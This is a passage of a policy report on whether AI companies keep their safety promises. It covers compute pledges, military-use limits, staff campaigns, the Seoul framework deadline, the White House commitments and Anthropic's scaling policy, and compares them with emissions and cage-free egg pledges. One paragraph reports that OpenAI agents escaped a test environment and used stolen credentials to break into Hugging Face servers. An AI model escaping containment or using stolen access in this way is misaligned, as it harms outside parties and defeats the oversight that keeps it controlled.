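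The computing pledge was harder to check than the commitment to release former employees, although its number makes it look more precise. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so a manager who gave the team 1% in the first year could say that the rest was coming, and nobody could prove otherwise until 2027. Only people inside could count the chips, and until May 2024 the exit agreements deterred them from complaining after they left. By contrast, every former employee could tell whether OpenAI had sent a letter of release.

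OpenAI also had less to lose by dropping the exit terms than by providing the computing power. It said it had never taken back anyone's equity, so dropping the terms meant giving up almost nothing. Keeping them after reporters had the documents would have alarmed current employees with a stake in the company and researchers it hoped to hire. But OpenAI needs computing power to train and sell models, so the safety team was competing with its products. This explains much of the difference in outcome, though perhaps not all of it. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, which became a smaller part of the total as it bought more chips. A schedule with an annual figure would at least have shown in the first year that the team was not getting its share, while its leaders were still there to object.

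### Anthropic's two limits on military use

In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two named limits, which hurt the company considerably. The decision came from its managers rather than from a staff campaign, but it prompted staff at Google and OpenAI to start campaigns.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The word "lawful" offers limited protection because, according to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the American government can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI,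 which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later an official ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

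The penalty went well beyond a lost contract. Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws and ordered military contractors not to do business with it, and President Trump announced a ban across the government. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimated the lost business at billions of dollars. That estimate comes from a party to a lawsuit, but even a fraction of it would mean that standing firm was expensive for Anthropic.

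The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the government-wide ban in March, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In August she struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

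The majority in Washington accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could together make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse expects the full court to agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

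Several things could explain why Anthropic held out. The limits were short and already in a signed contract, so managers could not abandon them by reinterpreting a principle. Hegseth's ultimatum was public and had a deadline, so everyone would notice a retreat. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety and might have lost some of them by backing down, although nobody has shown that this fear drove the decision. Amodei may also simply have believed in the limits. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

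The dispute also showed a disadvantage of clear limits. Because Anthropic had written down exactly what it would not allow, the government knew what to demand and could present Anthropic's refusal as evidence that it was an unreliable supplier. A company with a vaguer policy could have accepted the new term and said its policy had not changed.

Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic, a competitor. Some signed a court brief in a personal capacity, and nearly 900 signed an open letter, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, as quoted by The Decoder, urged the two companies' leaders to "stand together" in refusing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

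OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline and said the deal protected the same limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. That was a real concession, but customers, the press and staff were all putting pressure on the company at once, so it is weak evidence of what staff could have won alone.

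### The 2026 campaign inside Google

Google was also negotiating with the Pentagon, and Turner tried to stop it from accepting the same terms. His is the most detailed account of a staff campaign at an AI company, but it is one-sided, and he warns that readers cannot verify his reports of private conversations.

Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, but might care a lot about losing a few people it could not replace. He focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. More than 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do what he could to stop any deal that crossed two "basic red lines": surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they left foreigners out of the petition to improve its chances.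 Turner later regretted asking for so little.

In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner took this to mean that Dean would have to leave if Google signed the contract. But the pledge did not require any particular action if an employer agreed to terms that merely failed to rule out such weapons, so each signatory could decide what the pledge demanded. Dean also publicly signed the brief supporting Anthropic. Turner infers from the eventual contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but has no direct evidence of that.

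Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could check and could not easily drop. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to compile files from bulk data on people not already under investigation. An auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance with the rule on force. A review body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any case in which managers overruled it. To abolish the body, managers would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches. Turner wanted to prevent Google from removing these limits as quietly as it had removed its weapons pledge. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but according to Turner they never did.

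In late April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They wrote in their letter that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Quartz, 2026). This demand was blunter than Turner's, and he thought it drew the line in the wrong place, but it was easier to check. Google's staff cannot see what the military does with a model on a classified network, but they could probably have found out whether Google had supplied one. Turner writes that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

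Google signed within days. The reporting by Nolan and Turner allows a rough comparison of the three companies' positions:

| Company | Limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance | Could the company insist on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Yes in law, though it may not learn of a breach |
| OpenAI | Company says the same limits apply; some analysts see wide loopholes | Unclear, since it has published only part of the contract |
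| Google | Its AI "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No. It has no veto and must help adjust safety filters on request |

The staff demands of 2026 were at least as specific as the demand to cancel Maven, but they failed. Most of the likely reasons are unrelated to wording. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of classified systems. Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic. By 2026, its leaders were telling staff that they were proud to work with the military.

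Staff had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that people once used to organise. Many employees did not know about the deal. Protest had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired more than 50 workers, by the count of a group representing them, after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him* (Booth, 2026) reports that an AI engineer in Britain has since begun a legal claim alleging that Google sacked him for protesting about its work for Israel. This evidence comes from interviews and individual disputes, and nobody has measured how much leverage staff had in either year.

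The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under pressure from the 2018 staff campaign, and that the employees' brief supporting Anthropic had added to their doubts. A company that has given way to its staff before may find it harder to convince customers that it will not do so again.

Turner resigned after Google signed. He knows of one other person who resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Neither departure changed the contract. Turner's theory about scarce talent remains largely untested because, as far as outsiders know, nobody Google most needed to keep had threatened to leave before the decision was made.

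Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London have since tried to form a union. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the attempt, according to the union, although Google noted that the staff as a whole had not voted. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that they wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse may be the easiest of these to enforce, because the person who invokes it will know at once whether the company has honoured it. Google could change a restored pledge on its own, as it could the old one, unless it also agreed not to.

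### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) was citing reports that some of the allegedly shared information might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

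The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

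The researchers say the company put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. In the letter, which they addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

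Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. It may have good reasons not to, since repeating a secret would spread it further. Even a company that lets staff talk to outside evaluators has legitimate secrets to keep, such as security weaknesses. But the confidentiality rules that protect those secrets also cover much of the evidence needed to show that the company had broken a safety promise, and the company decides when an employee has violated the rules.

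The dismissals may therefore deter other staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The three researchers said they feared that what people inside and outside the company had heard about the case was already discouraging open disagreement. An employee who suspects a breach now has to weigh the chance to expose it against the risk of being dismissed over how the information got out. Internal reporting channels, such as Anthropic's, and whistleblower protection laws can lower that risk, but neither helps much if the employer can plausibly give another reason for the dismissal.

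More precise commitments could help both employees and the company here. If OpenAI had published a list of what an outside evaluator may see and which employees may provide it, Korbak could have pointed to the list, or OpenAI could have shown where he went beyond it. A general promise to welcome outside monitors leaves the employees who carry it out to guess how much they may share.

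## Company promises with deadlines, in and outside AI

If a promise has a deadline, outsiders know when they can start calling it broken. It is less clear whether deadlines make companies more likely to keep their promises. Research on protest demands is little help because most of it measures concessions rather than compliance, and only a few dated promises by AI companies have come due so far. Companies in other industries have made thousands of dated promises, and researchers and campaigners have counted how many the companies kept.

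### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) followed 1,041 firms that had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets were serious on paper. Each ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from either the firm's own operations or the energy it bought, and the average target was a cut of about 24%. The firms reported their own progress to CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' climate data.

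633 firms (61%) met their target, 88 (8%) reported missing it, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it before the final results were due, without having said they met it. Jiang and colleagues call this last group of targets "disappeared". Some of the firms had moved on to a more ambitious target for a later year, so a disappearance was not always a failure. But of the disappeared targets whose results the researchers could work out from reported emissions, 63% had been missed. If the same share held for all 320, about 200 firms missed their target without reporting it, more than twice the number that reported a miss. Only 15% of the disappearances came in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain many of them.

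The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. The media covered three of the 88 failures, all of which the firms had admitted. The researchers found no coverage of the disappeared targets. Share prices, the tone of media coverage and the number of shareholder proposals did not change significantly after a miss, and neither did rating agencies' environmental scores, with one minor exception. Yet both the tone of coverage and the scores had improved when firms announced the targets.

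The few exceptions suggest that publicity made the difference. News headlines reported that FedEx and Kraft Heinz had missed their targets. Over the following days, the two companies' shares did roughly 4% to 6% worse than expected, and the next year both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two firms are very weak evidence, and other news may have moved their shares. The pattern is also uncomfortable because these firms had been honest about missing their targets, while firms that quietly dropped theirs got no coverage.

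Other results in the study also suggest that scrutiny matters. Firms with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. But targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to be seen missing it.

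Every firm in this study had a deadline, so the study cannot show whether promises without deadlines would have done worse. It does show that a deadline alone brings little accountability, even when the promise is a number that the firm reports every year. Companies still make such promises. In *Emission Impossible*, Jones (2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and judges many of these targets to be at risk.

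### Cage-free eggs

Food companies have made similar promises under much closer scrutiny. From about 2015, animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of them to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain year. More than 1,000 of these pledges fell due in 2025. The groups list the companies and their deadlines, and check whether each company has kept its pledge by reading its public reports, asking its suppliers or relying on outside audits.

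Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research summary for animal advocates, gives fulfilment figures from the tracker Chicken Watch as of February 2026. Companies had fulfilled 93% of the pledges due in 2024 but only 64% of all those due in 2025 or earlier. The second group includes the older pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 alone must be lower than 64%.

Some of the late companies will probably catch up. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, found that as of July 2025 companies had met 92% of pledges due by 2024, compared with 89% in its report a year earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Bird flu also raised egg prices just before the 2025 deadline. But how companies chose their dates may matter as much. Faunalytics notes that many set a deadline because campaigners pressed them to, or copied a common benchmark, without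 a realistic schedule. A company that chose an earlier date may already have known where its eggs would come from. If so, the 93% partly reflects which companies picked 2024, and is weaker evidence of what a deadline can make a reluctant company do.

The figures also give a small restaurant chain the same weight as a giant supermarket group. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) reports that supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs, and that Kroger, Publix and Walmart are far behind. One researcher estimated that 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to keep their pledges. The actual share was 46%, up from 6% in 2015. Campaigners cannot credit the pledges with the whole rise, because ten states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha,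 2026) reports that most of the businesses in China that promised to switch by 2025 have not done so.

Companies kept 64% of these closely tracked pledges, while firms with emissions targets, which almost nobody tracked, met 61% of theirs. The similar rates don't establish that tracking made little difference, because changing an egg supplier and cutting a factory's emissions are different jobs, and the emissions results are self-reported. Still, the 64% figure shows that tracking a deadline does not guarantee compliance.

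The records differ much more in what happened to companies that fell short. Food companies also dropped promises quietly. Albertsons and Marriott removed their pledges to reach 100% cage-free eggs while still reporting progress, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder that follows the campaigns. But campaigners had kept records of the original promises and could publicly name the companies that dropped them. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) summarises a list of food manufacturers released that year by The Humane League, a campaign group. The group praised Hershey, Danone and Campbell's for finishing the switch, and criticised Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods for missing the 2025 date, removing their policies and not reporting progress.

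Campaigners can also punish a company that moves its date. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American grocery chains, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025. At the end of 2024 it moved the deadline to 2032 and did not commit to regular progress reports. Over the following year, animal welfare groups protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its shops are. In March 2026 it agreed to set benchmarks every two years, report annually and put up signs pointing shoppers to cage-free eggs.

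The company's deadline is still 2032, so the campaigners did not get back the seven years, but they won a series of earlier dates at which they can check on the company. Josh Balk, whose group the Accountability Board took part in the campaign, told Vox that the difference was "night and day". He helped negotiate the deal and has reason to praise it, but a benchmark in two years is easier to enforce than a promise for 2032.

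The same groups have had much less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge about chickens raised for meat. It also has deadlines and campaigners who track them, yet companies had fulfilled only 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported their progress. Faunalytics points out that this campaign is younger and that its pledge has five parts, including lower crowding, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. The breeds are the hardest part because they cost more to raise, so a company that makes the other four improvements and still fails is likely to have left out the breeds. A frontier safety framework looks more like this pledge than like a promise about eggs, because it has separate duties to test, secure, report and sometimes halt.

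### The Seoul deadline

The clearest dated promise in AI came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, which made the deadline 10 February 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also promised that each framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable", and that the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

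Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's list of companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the deadline did not prompt those. Naver, a South Korean internet company, followed within weeks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published their first frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the summit, and xAI published a draft. These six had waited most of nine months. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, and it is the best evidence from AI that a date can make companies act.

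The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were still missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline. Some may regard another document as their framework, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. Magic and NVIDIA, the two remaining companies on the list of twelve, were not among the original sixteen signatories. Later signatories brought the total to twenty, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new names as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

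Companies did worse on the contents than on publication. Comparing METR's findings with the list of original signatories gives these totals:

| Part of the Seoul promise | Original signatories, by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 10 of 16 |
| Include capability thresholds | 8 of 16 |
| Include conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 16 |
| Include conditions for halting development | 6 of 16 |

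Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all four. METR's categories do not match the Seoul wording exactly, since a company could define an intolerable risk without describing a capability. But the pattern makes sense, because publication is easier to check than content, and a company in a hurry will naturally put publication first. Cohere, for example, met the deadline, but Stelling and colleagues later scored its framework lowest of the twelve.

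The Seoul commitments set no penalty and named nobody to check compliance. A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), did so and published a tracker nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component of the promise. Meta had published on time, so the complaint against it was about content, while Mistral had not published at all. A headline that lists the two together is accurate but makes it harder to see which company missed the deadline.

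xAI's draft came with a second deadline. The company said it would release a revised version within three months. When that date passed in May 2025 with nothing published, the Midas Project pointed it out and the technology press picked up the story. xAI published the finished framework in August. The date made the delay obvious to anyone with a calendar, but the embarrassment did not produce the document for another three months. For the six companies that published nothing, there seems to have been no cost at all beyond a bad mark from a small nonprofit.

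### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was among the companies that met the Seoul deadline comfortably. A few weeks later, it was in a dispute over another promise, which had no deadline.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had made two promises that seemed to call for one, though neither set a deadline in days. In 2023 it promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, including its safety evaluations. At Seoul it promised to be open about how it was implementing its commitments and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in testing its models.

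Google defended the delay by calling the model "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company would publish the model card when it made the model generally available. By then anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a six-page card in mid-April, which outside experts criticised as sparse, and a fuller version near the end of the month. It declared the model generally available in June. The card was therefore between three and five weeks late by the ordinary definition of a release, though well ahead of time by Google's.

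The campaign group PauseAI used the ordinary definition. On 30 June about 60 of its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London and held a mock trial of the company for breaking its word. This narrow complaint helped PauseAI recruit politicians. At the end of August, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had been rigorously checked, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

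The letter asked Google to add deadlines and other missing details to a promise that was already fairly specific. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. The delay mattered for enforcement because a safety report that arrives after millions of people have begun using a model cannot inform the decision to release it. This is true even though, as far as anyone knows, publishing a model card a month late harmed nobody.

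Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro the same day it released the model that November. People outside the company cannot tell how much the protest or the letter influenced this. Journalists had criticised the earlier delay, and new laws in California and the European Union were about to impose their own publication requirements. Google could also have met the demand with little extra work, since it had presumably finished most of the testing before release.

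### Scores on the White House commitments

The White House promises behind this dispute allow a wider comparison, because sixteen companies agreed to the same eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments ranged from concrete measures to very general aims. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what each company had done by the end of 2024.

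They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance, became two questions: whether the company offered prizes or bounties for finding weaknesses in its AI systems, and whether its existing bounty programme covered them. Two researchers scored every company on every question from the company's own published documents. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

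Wang and colleagues did not test whether companies did better on the more specific commitments, but their scores make a rough comparison possible. The last column below is a judgement based on the wording:

| Commitment | Average score | Names definite actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Yes |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Yes |
| Research risks to society | 55% | No |
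| Share safety information | 53% | Partly |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | Yes |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Yes |

The five commitments that name definite actions average 50%, and the other three average 48%. Even that small advantage depends on the first row, where many companies got full marks simply because they made no models that produce audio or images. Without it, the specific commitments average 39%. (The abstract of the study gives 17% for protecting weights, which is what the average would be if Palantir had scored zero on it instead of full marks.)

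This result counts against the idea that companies keep specific promises more often, but the scoring favours vague ones. A company could earn the point for "protect children" by taking any constructive step. Meta earned it for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Credit for a bug bounty was harder to earn. Security scores have a different problem. A company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to publish how, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect.

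Comparing individual questions within a commitment avoids some of these problems, and it suggests that how burdensome a promise is matters more than how it is worded. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps promote them. Only five reported safety evaluations, though the two requests are about equally specific and belong to the same commitment. Google was counted among the five three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Likewise, all sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that convinced the researchers they shared non-public information with the government.

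Scores also differed by type of company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's members are mostly richer and have bigger safety teams, and several commitments made little sense for firms that mainly build on other people's models.

None of the eight commitments set a deadline for completion, so the study cannot show what effect deadlines would have had. There was also no arrangement for monitoring, so Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct companies' conduct from hundreds of scattered documents, and their results appeared two years after the first companies signed. They recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its promises, which is helpful, although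 a company may be generous when assessing itself.

### What a deadline needs

A deadline is only useful if everyone agrees what has to happen by then. Google could argue about its safety report because "release" had two meanings. Ahold Delhaize's deadline was the end of 2025, which it could not dispute. The safest wording for AI companies ties the deadline to an event outsiders can see, such as the day the public can first use a model.

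Someone also has to check, when the deadline arrives, whether a company has kept its promise. Companies publish their profits on dates announced in advance, and investors and reporters wait for the figures. In research that Jiang and colleagues cite, companies that miss their earnings targets see their share prices fall and their chief executives lose bonuses. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed announcement dates for emissions results, to draw similar attention, and institutions that track what happened to each target. The Paris summit gave reporters a reason to check on the Seoul commitments, but neither the companies nor the governments had named anyone to announce which companies had met them.

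Volunteers have filled some of the gap in AI. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, published a list of their commitments and asked readers to send in any that were missing. With such a list, a company can't erase a promise by deleting a web page. But the list depends on one or two people updating it, and a promise that falls due in four years may outlast their interest or funding. Naming the monitor in the promise would be more reliable, especially if the company also agreed to give that monitor the evidence.

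If a company doesn't say whether it met a commitment, the monitor should count the commitment as missed. Counting only the emissions targets that firms reported as failed would have found 88 and overlooked the 320 that disappeared. This rule would sometimes be unfair to a company that had replaced its target with a better one, but that company could easily explain the change. The rule would also remove the incentive to keep quiet, which currently makes admitting a failure riskier than saying nothing.

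Long promises need interim deadlines. The firms whose emissions targets disappeared had more often been behind schedule in earlier years, so a halfway check would have caught many of them while they could still recover. OpenAI's four-year promise of computing power for safety research had no such check. The two-year benchmarks that Ahold Delhaize accepted are a sensible model for any AI promise that takes more than a year to fulfill.

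Breaking a promise must also have a consequence, and campaigners can impose one on only a few companies at a time. Many of the largest American animal welfare groups took about a year to get one grocery company to act, while more than a thousand pledges were falling due. Shoppers are unlikely to impose a consequence themselves. In one survey, 46% of a grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise, but in another survey, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their shop had made one. AI campaigners are fewer, but they have only about twenty companies to follow. They could prepare well before a deadline by saving the original wording, deciding what would count as a breach and briefing sympathetic politicians. PauseAI sent its letter five months after the release it complained about, by which time Google had published the report.

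Deadlines also have drawbacks. A company that must publish by Monday may publish something thin, as xAI did with its draft, and a safety team rushing to finish an evaluation may miss what a slower one would have found. Even governments move inconvenient dates. Open Philanthropy reports that Arizona's governor delayed the state's ban on caged eggs by seven years. A calendar date is also the wrong trigger for many of the most serious AI promises, because nobody knows when a model will first be able to help someone build a weapon. Those promises have to be triggered by the capability itself, with any deadline counted from when the company detects it. Dates work better for routine duties such as publishing test results, and Anthropic has since put its risk reports on a schedule.

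## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic made it its central safety promise to stop training or releasing models if their abilities exceeded its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had to meet the hardest parts. Nine months later it delayed training a new model, although no published rule required it to.

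### The levels and the duty to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each level included measures against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, and that the company had hoped to add the details as it got closer.

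The duty to pause followed from the levels. If a new model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had not finished building, the company could not train or release it until they were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the sentence.

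Anthropic wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it wanted rivals to copy the policy. It also expected that no single company could implement the safeguards required at the highest levels. It hoped that by the time models reached those levels, evidence of their abilities would have persuaded governments and other developers to act together.

The promise named a trigger and a costly action, which makes it a decision-point commitment, though Anthropic itself judged whether the trigger had occurred.

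### Changes before ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic loosened several terms of its policy in the twenty months before it first had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of these lapses had created much risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay.

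The revised policy extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic would make a case that each model was far enough from a threshold, rather than run tests fixed in advance. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on outside computers would automatically have needed stricter safeguards, but now this ability would only prompt more testing and faster preparation.

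Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing, and the same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Still, outsiders know about the late tests only because the rule set a numerical deadline and Anthropic chose to report missing it before relaxing it.

Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it needed the ASL-3 safeguards. It had originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 31 March it dropped that promise, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Without the change, it would have had to give the public a set of ASL-4 tests within about two months.

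On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of the weights. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the control of a capable government. Now it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic reasoned in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk.

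Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for it as a precaution. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included tighter security, rewards for people who found ways around the protections, and classifiers, which are separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous content.

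This was the only time Anthropic had to act on the ASL-3 promise in its original form, and it kept the promise. It did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was. But Anthropic edited the security standard eight days before it had to meet it, which raises the suspicion that it could not have met the old one. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is true, but they can see what changed, because Anthropic published the edit along with a marked-up copy of the old text.

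### What the February 2026 rewrite replaced

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a comprehensive rewrite.

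Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept a table of dangerous abilities but split the response to each into two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" about what every developer should do. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

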